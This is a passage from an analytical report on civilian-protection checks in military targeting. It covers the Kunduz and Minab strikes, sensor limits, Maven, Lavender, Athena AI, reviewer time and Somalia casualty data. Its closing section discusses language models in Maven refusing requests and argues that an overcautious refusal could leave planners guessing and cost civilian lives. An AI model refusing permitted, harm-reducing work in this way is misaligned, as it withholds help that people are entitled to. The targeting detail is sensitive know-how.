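Such a check protects only listed places. If the crew had picked out a block of flats that matched the description, the list might have been no help. The ground force knew which building they wanted hit, and the crew knew which building they were looking at. The underlying mistake was to compare the two through a verbal description that fitted both. CENTCOM lists poor communication and coordination among the human errors and adds that process and equipment failures made them worse. Putting the list on every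 aircraft could still have left many of these problems unfixed.

The attack also took longer to stop because information was scattered. The crew began firing at about 2:08 a.m. From about 2:19, MSF staff told US government representatives that the hospital was under fire, but at first it was unclear who was attacking it. Their messages passed through several levels of command before the special forces commander on the ground realised what was happening and halted the strike at about 2:38, some 19 minutes after the first warnings.

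The duty to stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful therefore needs its own joint check. The people who could stop the gunship did not know, as the people under fire did, that the building was a hospital. In a kill web, the delay in stopping an attack could easily be longer, since the weapon might belong to a force that nobody nearby has dealt with. Anyone who receives a call from people under attack needs to be able to look up the location and see at once which unit is attacking it.

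### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first morning of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Human Rights Watch (2026) verified 14 videos and photographs taken just after the strike or during the rescue. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

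The evidence that the United States was responsible is strong. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack and concluded that at least one US missile had hit the school. A preliminary US assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official cited in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles. The US government had not formally accepted responsibility when the mission reported in September.

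Public images also show that the building had been a school for years. It stood beside a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military, and had once belonged to the same compound. An analysis of satellite images in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website and was marked on Google Maps.

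Much less is certain about why the US military attacked it. Members of Congress say an outside general submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October, so almost everything known about the decision comes from unnamed officials speaking to journalists. These officials agree that US records still listed the site as a military facility, and they describe facts that were scattered, missing or overridden.

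The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the internal investigation and published its findings on 18 September 2026. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises them together with an earlier Bloomberg report from June. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database for targeting. If this account is right, part of the US government had a clue for more than six years, but it never reached the people who planned the strike.

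The planners seem to have lacked other facts too, since they used outdated satellite imagery and the United States had few human sources in southern Iran. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report reprinted by Oman Observer, says that when the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA) target data is old, officers are supposed to update it with newer imagery from another agency. It also says that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which may be why nobody had updated the entry.

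CENTCOM's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and Torpey reports that no such team reviewed the site before the launch. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 86 seconds. Bloomberg's sources believed this pace had reduced the time for further confirmation.

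The most serious allegation came from CNN on 7 July 2026. Its sources alleged that military databases had carried warnings about badly outdated intelligence on sites in Iran, and that senior commanders disregarded them when approving strikes, including the one that hit the school. A follow-up by Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats the allegation and cites two sources who claimed that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. According to Harici, a Turkish outlet that summarised the CNN report, the warnings were automated and built into the database that staff used to develop targets.

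If CNN's sources are right, a check correctly flagged old data but made no difference because it could only warn. Commanders who ignore such a warning know that they can't be sure what is there, but they do not necessarily know that they are about to hit a school. Ignoring it is still serious under the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, particularly when a new satellite image might have settled the question.

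Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission concluded that the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. CENTCOM's Kunduz summary, by contrast, states that the label "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. The mission is not a court, and reasonable grounds are weaker than proof at a trial. Still, if recklessness is enough for a war crime, a commander who overrides a warning is in more legal danger than one who never received it, and some commanders might then prefer systems that give fewer warnings. A force should record who had access to each warning, so that nobody benefits from choosing not to look at it.

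Minab gives little support to the argument about products, because the most obvious missing safeguard was an expiry time on target data, which a single node can enforce. The database reportedly had something close to this, but it only issued a warning. A block instead of a warning might have saved the school. It might also have stopped much of the opening attack, if many other targets carried the same warning. That risk would have been a good reason to start refreshing the data months earlier.

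The two strikes went wrong in nearly opposite ways. At Kunduz the crew had an apparently lawful target but aimed at the wrong building. At Minab the missiles seem to have hit the place the planners had selected, but the planners were wrong about what it was. Positive identification at the last moment could have prevented the Kunduz attack, but it might have made the Minab attack look sound, since the building matched its coordinates. Any later check that relied on the same database entry would have repeated its mistake. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail together because they rely on the same faulty source.

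### Whether AI played a part at Minab

US forces' use of AI in the wider campaign is well established, but the public evidence does not show that AI caused the strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials as saying that the military used Maven, Palantir's targeting software, to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. That report does not establish what Maven did with this building.

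According to Bloomberg's sources, however, staff entered the school site into Maven with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. The sources also said that some CENTCOM personnel relied on the software too heavily, and that some expected it, for unclear reasons, to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

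Even if all of this is true, the original mistake was in the military's records, and Maven passed it on. None of these accounts describes an AI model classifying a picture of the school as a naval base. The software may still have done harm by turning an old entry into a recommendation that staff could mistake for a fresh assessment. It also cut the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, which left staff less time in which they might have noticed a playground.

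Accounts of Anthropic's language model Claude, which worked with Maven, are harder to reconcile. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times text in Oman Observer says that Claude does not directly create targets. Neither shows that Claude had any role in choosing the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports the retired general David Petraeus's own assessment that a person made the final decision. His view is consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which Maven informed a human decision and did not order or carry out the attack.

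CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts also don't fully fit together. If the database contained automated warnings, it is odd that Maven's users were waiting for Maven to provide them. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over from the database into Maven, so senior commanders knew about them but the staff working on the lists did not. Or the two groups of sources may be describing different stages of the process. The Pentagon's report could settle this. The military needs to carry the warnings over if they were lost between systems, or change who can dismiss them if everyone saw them.

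Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the work, reports that Palantir has since added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies already, but they can compare only the records they can reach. They could review the Minab entry today and miss the inconsistency unless someone has also connected the system that held the analyst's 2019 note.

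## Checks at the sensor

Every entry in a targeting database starts with an observation. It is best to record immediately when and where the sensor made it and how good the view was, because those details may be impossible to reconstruct years later. A sensor can also detect signs that a person or place has legal protection. But most of the legal questions depend on facts that no sensor records, and a planner who puts checks at the sensor may easily expect too much of software that recognises only appearances.

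The camera on the drone following the truck records an image and the time. The drone's position and the camera's angle give an estimate of the truck's location. Software may add a label, such as "rocket launcher, 87 percent". An infrared camera records heat, so it also works at night. Radar measures distance and speed from the echoes of radio waves, but it cannot detect a painted emblem. A signals receiver can identify a type of air-defence radar from its transmissions, but only while the radar is transmitting.

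### Minimum standards for the data

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* provides for target selection standards, which set how accurate and how recent a detection must be. They cover the error in the target's location, the target's minimum size, whether it is moving and when the sensor detected it. Commanders set these standards in advance, which should make it harder to relax them for a tempting target.

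Palantir's developer documentation shows how software can store such a standard. The fields include the maximum location error in metres, the maximum age of the intelligence in seconds, and whether the standard applies to mobile or immobile targets. A force can link each standard to a type of target, an area and a type of ammunition.

Location data goes out of date faster for mobile targets than for immobile ones. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 670 metres in a minute, which is more than the distance between the hospital in Kunduz and the building the crew meant to attack. A week-old photograph of a bridge still gives its correct location but doesn't show who is on it now. Information about a target's location and about nearby civilians therefore needs separate age limits, even when both come from the same photograph.

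A location error also means little without a probability. Engineers often give the error as the radius of a circle that should contain the true position a certain share of the time. If errors are equally likely in every direction and follow the usual bell curve, a radius of 20 metres at 50 percent is equivalent to about 36 metres at 90 percent. If a farmhouse is 30 metres from the truck, a crew who mistook the 20-metre figure for a 90 percent radius would wrongly think the house was outside the 90 percent circle.

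A sensor can check whether an image is good enough more reliably by applying limits to things it measures directly, such as the distance to the target and the number of pixels across it, than by using a general-purpose AI model. *DistortBench* (2026) tested 18 models that can interpret images, and the best one identified the type of distortion 61.9 percent of the time. People also found the task hard, scoring 65.7 percent on a smaller sample.

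### Stamps and gaps

A time stamp should give the time of the observation. If software shows only when an entry was last edited, a clerk who corrects a spelling mistake can make a ten-year-old picture look new. An origin stamp should identify the sensor and show whether the item is the original recording or derived from it. If the drone's video leads to an AI label, an analyst's note and a report from an ally, staff could take these for three independent sources when all three depend on one camera. The stamps help only if later nodes preserve them. They can also be wrong from the start, since a drone that takes its time and position from satellite navigation may record both incorrectly if an enemy fakes the signal.

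A sensor should also report which areas it has not observed. "No civilians detected" could mean that a drone's camera searched a farmyard and found it empty, or that it never pointed there. Even a thorough search of the yard would not show whether anyone is inside the farmhouse. The sensor's message should list the areas it searched, the areas it could not see and the time of its last clear view. Each drone can report only its own gaps, so the system must check all the sensors together to report that none has observed the farm since Tuesday.

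Such notices are easy to confuse with warnings that a user's copy of the data differs from the database. Palantir's sample code, for example, includes a message that users should reload their data because the software could not keep track of all the changes. Reloading does not help when the database itself holds outdated information, as it apparently did for the school in Minab.

### Signs of protection

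The red cross and red crescent were designed for human eyes, and the crew at Kunduz could not readily see an emblem in the dark. ICRC's *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* describes tests in which special tape made the red cross visible to infrared cameras in many situations, by day and by night. The remedy is cheap, but it works only if the hospital has the tape and the attacker has a suitable camera with a clear view.

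*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that hospitals transmit their protected status. In one version, a hospital sends out a radar signal. The approaching system works out where the signal comes from and checks a database for a protected site registered there. It then sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital and breaks off the attack if the tag responds. Each step guards against a false signal but needs equipment or a connection that may fail. If the system cannot reach the database, the proposal allows for a person to decide.

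Wounded and surrendering soldiers are much harder to protect this way because most carry no emblem. Software would have to recognise their condition from ordinary or infrared video, and a wounded soldier on the ground can look much like one lying in ambush. Hinck and colleagues also consider putting radio tags on all hand-held weapons and treating anyone without a tag as protected. They acknowledge that every country would have to take part. Even then, a soldier could gain protection by removing the tag, so the idea seems unworkable. In a working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) says that anti-personnel autonomous weapons would put wounded, sick and surrendering combatants at risk.

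### Annotating or blocking

If a drone's software finds a red cross and deletes the image so that nobody can use it for targeting, planners considering an attack on an ammunition depot next door lose the evidence that a hospital is within range of the blast. Deleting uncertain detections can also remove evidence that planners need. For example, the software might detect ten shapes near a truck and give each a 40 percent chance of being a person. If it reports only those above 80 percent, headquarters receives a count of zero, although the best estimate is four people if the percentages are accurate.

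False alarms are another reason not to let recognition software block by itself. A drone might film 1,000 vehicles in a day, ten of them ambulances. If the software flags nine of the ambulances and, by mistake, 5 percent of the other vehicles, only nine of its roughly 59 flags are right. If each flag deletes an image, the force loses its images of about 50 other vehicles, perhaps including the launcher, and one ambulance still gets no protection. Labeling the flagged images instead would only require somebody to look at about 59 of them.

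The images may also be useful for purposes other than attack. A picture of families near the truck could prompt a warning to them or a delay. *DisasterVLG* (2026) describes how visual evidence helps humanitarian organisations decide where to respond first, and *ATRACT* (2026) concerns a robotic system to support the triage of casualties. In a fictional scenario in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a drone detects wounded soldiers near the fighting and reports them through an AI assistant to its operator, who can then send help.

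Labels can also be misused. Hinck and colleagues mention a drone in Ukraine that dropped grenades on an apparently injured soldier, and a label that locates wounded people would make such an attack easier. A force should record who opens the labelled images and punish those who use them to attack the wounded. That seems better than deleting the images, which would also hide the wounded from medics.

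A block at the sensor still has one good use. If an observation fails the minimum standard, the software can withhold targeting coordinates while still passing on the image with a label explaining why. This block depends on measurements and a limit the commander has already set, so it is less likely to be wrong than one based on what an object appears to be. The staff still receive everything the sensor recorded about civilians, and the only coordinates withheld are ones they should not have used.

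### Appearance and legal status

The ICRC describes how autonomous weapons match heat, shape, speed or other signals to a "target profile". Recognition software on a drone works similarly. These features are proxies for the legal status that the attacker needs to establish. NATO divides positive identification into function and location. A sensor can measure location, but function usually has to be inferred from appearance.

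How well a proxy indicates legal status depends on the target. Sari contrasts the Harpy, which detects a hostile radar by the emission that makes it a target, with systems that have learned what a type of vehicle looks like. The emission is a strong proxy, but it does not show whose radar it is if both armies own the same model. Appearance and legal status also nearly coincide for missiles and warships. According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons have so far mostly attacked these and radars. But a farmer's truck that soldiers may have borrowed can look the same whether or not it is a lawful target.

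Better cameras do little to solve this. Suppose the software is right 95 percent of the time when it labels a vehicle as a certain model of truck, and soldiers are using 60 percent of the trucks of that model in the area. If none of the misidentified vehicles is a lawful target, a vehicle with that label has a 57 percent chance of being in military use. Raising the software's accuracy to 99 percent increases that chance only to about 59 percent. An officer would be seriously mistaken to read "95 percent" on the screen as the chance that the target is lawful. Evidence of how the truck is being used, such as video of soldiers loading rockets, would help more.

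Evidence of conduct also needs interpreting. In the Airwars story, software labels objects as crates and the four people loading them as men of military age, based on their size and walk. The analyst concludes that they are moving weapons. That conclusion could be wrong even if every label is correct, since men also load trucks with food. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, warns of the opposite kind of generalisation, in which a system starts to treat all ambulances or school buses as targets after fighters misuse one. The case is hypothetical, but it suggests that engineers should not let software update its own target profiles from recent attacks.

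The legally important cases are often the unusual ones, such as a school inside what used to be a military compound. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tested eight models on images that contradict common expectations. Three small open models scored 35 to 37 percent, compared with roughly 80 percent on normal images, and the commercial models also lost about 30 percent. The small models date from 2024 and newer ones may do better, but a drone with limited computing power may have to run a small model.

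### How recognition fails in poor conditions

Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle (*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, 2025). They covered more and more of each image with grey shapes that imitated rain, snow or obstacles. One model identified 81 percent of the vehicles in clear images. With about 80 percent of the image covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points for solid bars and by 60.2 points for simulated rain. Streaks spread across the image evidently reduced accuracy more than large obstacles that left whole parts of the vehicle visible.

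Extra training helped much more in clear conditions than in snow. When the team trained the final layer of another model on 16 photographs of each vehicle, its accuracy on clear images rose from 55.6 to 88 percent. The published robustness scores imply that its average accuracy across all levels of simulated snow, from none to total coverage, rose only from about 30 to 32 percent. A buyer who saw only the clear-weather results would greatly overestimate the improvement in snow. However, real rain rarely hides 80 percent of a vehicle, and grey streaks only approximate rain.

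Camouflage has a similar effect. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and tested it on 303 real photographs of camouflaged ones. Its score fell from 86.6 to 56.8 on a 0-to-100 scale that measures how accurately it identifies and locates vehicles. Adding AI-generated pictures of camouflaged vehicles to the training data raised the score to 69.9. Drawing black bars over the training photographs instead raised it to 62.6, so training on partly hidden vehicles accounts for some of the gain. Most of the test photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the detector would probably do worse on images from a drone several kilometres away.

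Both TNO studies included only military vehicles. They measured how often software confuses one tank with another, an error that rarely affects whether an attack is lawful. Labelling a civilian vehicle as military matters most here, and a force should measure that error separately, using the tractors, buses and trucks common in the area.

Deception is harder to measure because the enemy adapts. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested printed patterns on the hulls of hostile uncrewed boats. When the attacker had full access to the detection software, the patterns hid the boat from one detector in 6 of 33 images and from another in 8 of 35. Severe glare and spray raised the share of missed boats by up to 22 percentage points. None of 420 attempts made the software label a hostile boat as harmless. These tests covered only disguise. A decoy makes something worthless look like a target,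 so good results against disguise are no reason to trust the software with decoys. A dummy launcher beside a farmhouse, for example, could draw an attack that endangers a family for no military gain.

Unfamiliar terrain also causes problems for detectors. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, used AI-generated aerial images to adapt vehicle detectors to new places, which improved scores by 4 to 23 percent over detectors trained only on the original location. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection, found that the ranking of detectors changed on new ground and that larger models did not consistently perform better there. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes similar problems in infrared detection when place, weather and altitude change.

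A force needs to test its software where it will fight, and repeat the tests when the season or the enemy's camouflage changes. The sensor should record the weather, distance and viewing angle with each label. Staff can then look up how often the software was wrong in similar conditions, which is safer than relying on the software's own confidence score.

### What a sensor can settle

Sensors provide better evidence for holding fire than for attacking. A visible red cross or a raised white flag should make the staff stop and look again, but the absence of either is weak evidence that an attack would be lawful. The table applies this to the ten legal questions set out earlier.

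| Legal question | What a sensor can settle alone | What it can only inform |
|---|---|---|
| Does the target have special protection? | Whether it detects an emblem or protective signal | Whether an unmarked site is protected, or a marked one has lost its protection |
| Is the evidence reliable? | Whether its own data meet the standards for age and location error | Whether the enemy is deceiving it, and whether other sources are independent |
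| Is it a military objective? | Very little, though a clear view of a tank comes close | Use, purpose and military advantage |
| Do the rules of engagement allow the attack? | Whether the target is inside a permitted area, if the sensor carries the map | Everything else in the orders |
| Would another target bring a similar advantage with less danger to civilians? | Nothing | How many people are visible near each target |
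| Which weapon and method would do least harm to civilians? | Nothing | Terrain, weather and the positions of visible people |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Nothing | The number of people in view and the areas it could not see |
| Must the attacker warn civilians? | Nothing | Whether people are present, and whether they leave after a warning |
| Is this the object that was assessed? | Whether it is the same object the sensor has tracked without a break | Whether it matches the approved target's file |
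| Must the attack stop? | Whether something visible has changed | Whether the change makes the attack unlawful |

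## Checks in target-nomination tools and the AI models behind them

A target-nomination tool combines data from many sensors and databases and proposes people or objects to attack. It can compare facts that no single sensor has, usually while staff still have time to recheck them. But it can also turn a guess into an official-looking entry on a target list, and it can produce candidates faster than anyone can read the evidence for them.

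### From a detection to a candidate target

Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Maven, the US tool, can process feeds from more than 150 kinds of sensors, including video, radar and radio signals. Image-recognition software then finds people, vehicles and equipment, records their locations, and sorts them into friendly, enemy and civilian. This sorting comes close to a legal conclusion, but camera images often don't provide enough evidence for one.

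The Pentagon has publicly demonstrated the next steps. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user selects a detection, compares the available weapons by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result. Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven* quotes the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer summarizing the process as "Left click, right click, left click." He said the work used to take hours and eight or nine separate systems. Time to strike, distance and fuel don't measure danger to civilians. Maven may well show that danger too, but a planner should ask at which step the staff see it.

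Under pressure, people can easily mistake a detection for a target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid on the Syrian compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. By the survivor's account, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was in it.

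Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") mainly proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender proposes people. The Israeli military said in November 2023 that Habsora quickly recommends targets and an analyst makes a separate identification, with the aim that the two match. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said earlier that year that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war.

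Most public information about Lavender comes from journalists. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six intelligence officers, reported in April 2024 that the software learned from data on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled those members. Sharing a messaging group with a known fighter could raise a person's score, although a fighter's cousin or doctor might also be in such a group. Commanders chose the score above which a person became a candidate, so they could lengthen the list without new evidence by lowering that threshold. The officers said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people and was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would be up to about 3,700 people.

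The Israeli military disputes this. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence about members of armed groups, and denies using AI to identify or predict who is a member.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that both Israeli tools could in principle pass a formal weapons review, because the main problem is how staff use them. Maven began as an aid to analysing video, but operators experimented with it and turned it into a targeting tool. Assaad and Dorsey think such a change in use calls for a new review.

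### What to check in each nomination

Software can compare a nominated target with the no-strike list as soon as the target has coordinates. The comparison should measure the distance to the edge of the protected site and allow for error in the target's location. Suppose the list records a hospital as a point at its gate, and the grounds stretch back 150 metres. A target 140 metres straight back from the gate is inside the grounds, but it passes a check that looks for listed points within 100 metres. The software should repeat the comparison whenever the list or the target's position changes.

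A nomination usually combines facts with different age limits. A truck's location may be two minutes old, while the report that soldiers are using the truck dates from last week. The tool should treat the whole nomination as expired when any essential fact expires.

The database at Minab reportedly only warned about old data. Blocking a target with old data is less disruptive at nomination than later, because staff can get a new image to lift the block and nobody is waiting to fire. If 300 of 1,000 nominations contain expired facts and each needs ten minutes of an analyst's time, the force still needs 50 hours of work before it can use them all. Commanders should know that figure before they set the date of an attack.

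A rule that requires a second source helps only if that source is independent of the first. Suppose that one in ten suspected buildings houses an enemy headquarters. A source correctly identifies 90 percent of the headquarters and wrongly reports one at 10 percent of the other buildings. After one such report, the chance that a building is a headquarters is 50 percent. A second report from an equally good, independent source raises it to 90 percent. If the second report repeats the first in different words, the chance is still 50 percent.

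Software can use the sensors' origin stamps to count items from the same recording only once. Likewise, if a Lavender-type score draws on a man's phone records, those records cannot also serve as the second source. Stamps cannot reveal every shared origin, because two informants who heard the same rumour will look independent.

Every nomination should also state its legal basis. For an object, the analyst would choose between nature, location, purpose and use, and link the evidence for that choice. Later nodes can use the choice to identify what could change, such as how a borrowed truck is being used. For a person, "member of an armed group" and "taking a direct part in the fighting now" need different evidence and go out of date at different rates. Resemblance to known members is neither of these, though it may be a reason to investigate. A menu of legal grounds can become a formality if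 analysts always pick the same one, so the tool should reject any entry that has no evidence attached.

Reviewers also need to see the evidence against nominating a target next to the evidence for it, because an analyst who sees only a high score and the facts supporting it has little reason to look further. The screen should show conflicting reports, innocent explanations, and any searches that nobody has made. If video shows men loading crates, the screen might also show that a food warehouse operates at the same address and that no sensor has observed the inside.

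These checks should have different powers. Software can reliably block a nomination when the target matches a no-strike entry, a fact has expired or a field is empty, because it only has to compare records. If it is unclear whether two sources are independent, the software should refer the question to an analyst. When it finds evidence against a target, it should interrupt the reviewer, but a person has to weigh the evidence.

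### Athena AI

Athena AI, from Brisbane, Australia, looks for what a force may not attack. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes software that recognises non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury, then alerts the operator. The developers worked through scenarios written by a former military lawyer. They also produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework with philosophers, lawyers and human-factors experts, and reviewed it every six months. The screen shows the likely blast damage and the software's confidence, so operators can see some of the basis for an alert.

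Bornstein co-founded the company, so this is partly a developer's account of his own product. He told Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge* about a test by Australia's defence science agency, in which soldiers who direct air strikes used Athena while civilians and protected people changed roles around them. He said the soldiers' decisions were faster and more lawful, but he gave no figures for how large the improvement was or how often the software missed somebody.

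If target-nomination software recognises 90 percent of protected people and its misses are independent, it has a 41 percent chance of missing at least one of five protected people near a target.

SightLine Applications, a US video-processing company, bought Athena AI in March 2025 and renamed itself Sightline Intelligence. Vertical Aviation International's *Acron Technologies acquires Sightline Intelligence* (2026) reports that Acron completed its purchase of Sightline on 24 April. Defense Advancement reports that Sightline announced tools in June that let customers retrain the Athena models on their own data and add new classes of target. The first deliveries were due in July. The list of what customers can adapt covers targets, sensors and terrain, and does not mention protected people or symbols. Retraining a model for new objects can make it worse at recognising old ones, so a force should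 retest Athena's original alerts after every change.

Athena AI's product sheet, *Athena Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists faster attacks as the first benefit and better compliance with the law as the second. Whether civilians benefit depends partly on how a force uses the time it saves, since it could recheck targets or attack more of them.

### How long a reviewer has

US forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) estimates the staff needed to review half that number individually, assuming 15 to 30 minutes per recommendation. The 500 reviews would take 125 to 250 hours and require 16 to 32 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting commanders, legal advisers or any second review.

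The table applies the same arithmetic to all 1,000 targets and assumes that every reviewer works eight hours without breaks or other tasks.

| Reviewers over the day | Minutes per target with one reviewer each | Minutes per target with two reviewers each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 32 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 63 | 30.2 | 15.1 |

The row for 20 people is realistic. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people, according to C4ISRNET's account of the report. Many of the people no longer needed presumably did clerical work that software does better. But some may have caught errors while copying data between systems, and a force that removes them should find out whether it has lost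 those checks.

The actual time available for each review could be longer or shorter than the table shows. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets weeks earlier, when they had much more time, though an early review helps only if the facts have not changed since. Reviewers must also read the nominations they reject. If they turn down half, they must read 2,000 to approve 1,000, which halves the time in each row. Nominations also arrive unevenly. If 500 arrive within six hours and each takes 20 minutes to review, the force needs 28 reviewers on duty, twice as many as if all 1,000 arrived evenly over the day.

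Militaries say people remain in charge. The Israeli military says its analysts must examine each proposed target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. According to Buzatu, US officials have said that current AI should not kill without human involvement. Palantir says its technology helps protect civilians.

Critics doubt that human reviewers can do much to check these tools' recommendations. Officers told +972 Magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a person whom Lavender had marked, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that speakers at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 raised the same concern about speed. Buzatu argues that to exercise real judgement, reviewers need to see the basis for a recommendation and how uncertain it is, and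 they need enough time, the authority to refuse, and a record of who reviewed what.

Both accounts could be true, since an army can require an independent examination and still give its analysts 20 seconds to do it. Buzatu notes that public reporting on Iran describes no review staff as large as she calculates would be needed, but that this does not prove there was none. A force could settle much of the argument by publishing how many reviewers it had, how long they typically took and how many nominations they rejected.

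A tool can also enforce a minimum review time by limiting how many nominations it releases each hour. If each nomination takes 20 minutes to review, 20 reviewers on duty can handle 60 an hour. Sandboxx reports that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 an hour, which would require about 333 reviewers on duty at once. The tool could hold the excess in a queue, with the most urgent first, and let nominations expire if their evidence becomes too old. Commanders will dislike the limit, but without it reviewers would have to spend less time on each nomination to keep up.

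### What happened when Maven reached Somalia

Supporters of such tools often say the tools will reduce civilian harm. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's study of an early test of that claim. The US military introduced Maven's image recognition at a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. The study compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before the introduction with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

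| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect an increase in that average to 0.52. This increase is uncertain, because the shares in the last row correspond to roughly 9 strikes before and just over 30 after, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

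The study also cannot show that Maven caused either increase. The US military has not revealed which strikes used it. In 2017, before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The government loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Some of the "before" period therefore fell under the looser rules, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

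Shabibi draws a more modest conclusion than the headline figures suggest, finding no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this, although they would probably not show a small improvement even if there had been one. The early software was weak. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent, though these figures are not specific to Somalia. Today's Maven uses much newer models.

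The number of civilian deaths is also disputed. Airwars' archive page *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 since 2007, based on reports that it considers fair or that US forces have confirmed, while US forces accept five. The study's minimum is higher, at 104 for just four years, so the two Airwars counts evidently use different standards of evidence.

The published article contains Palantir's defence of its technology but no reply from the Pentagon. Repeating the study would now be harder because US Africa Command stopped releasing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). A force that wants to know whether its tool helps should record which nominations came from the tool and compare the results with those of similar attacks planned without it.

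### When a general-purpose model refuses

These tools now include general-purpose language models, the kind used in chatbots. Defense One (2026) reports that Claude is part of the Maven system, and CSIS lists generative AI among Maven's baseline capabilities. A user might ask such a model to summarise intercepted calls, merge two reports or draft a nomination. Developers train these models to refuse some harmful requests, so a refusal can look like another legality check.

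Checking legality in the model is difficult because a request seldom describes the operation it is for. Suppose an officer asks what time of day most people are inside a certain building. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would need the answer, but so would a planner trying to strike while the building is empty. If the model refuses the planner, the staff may have to guess, and more civilians may die.

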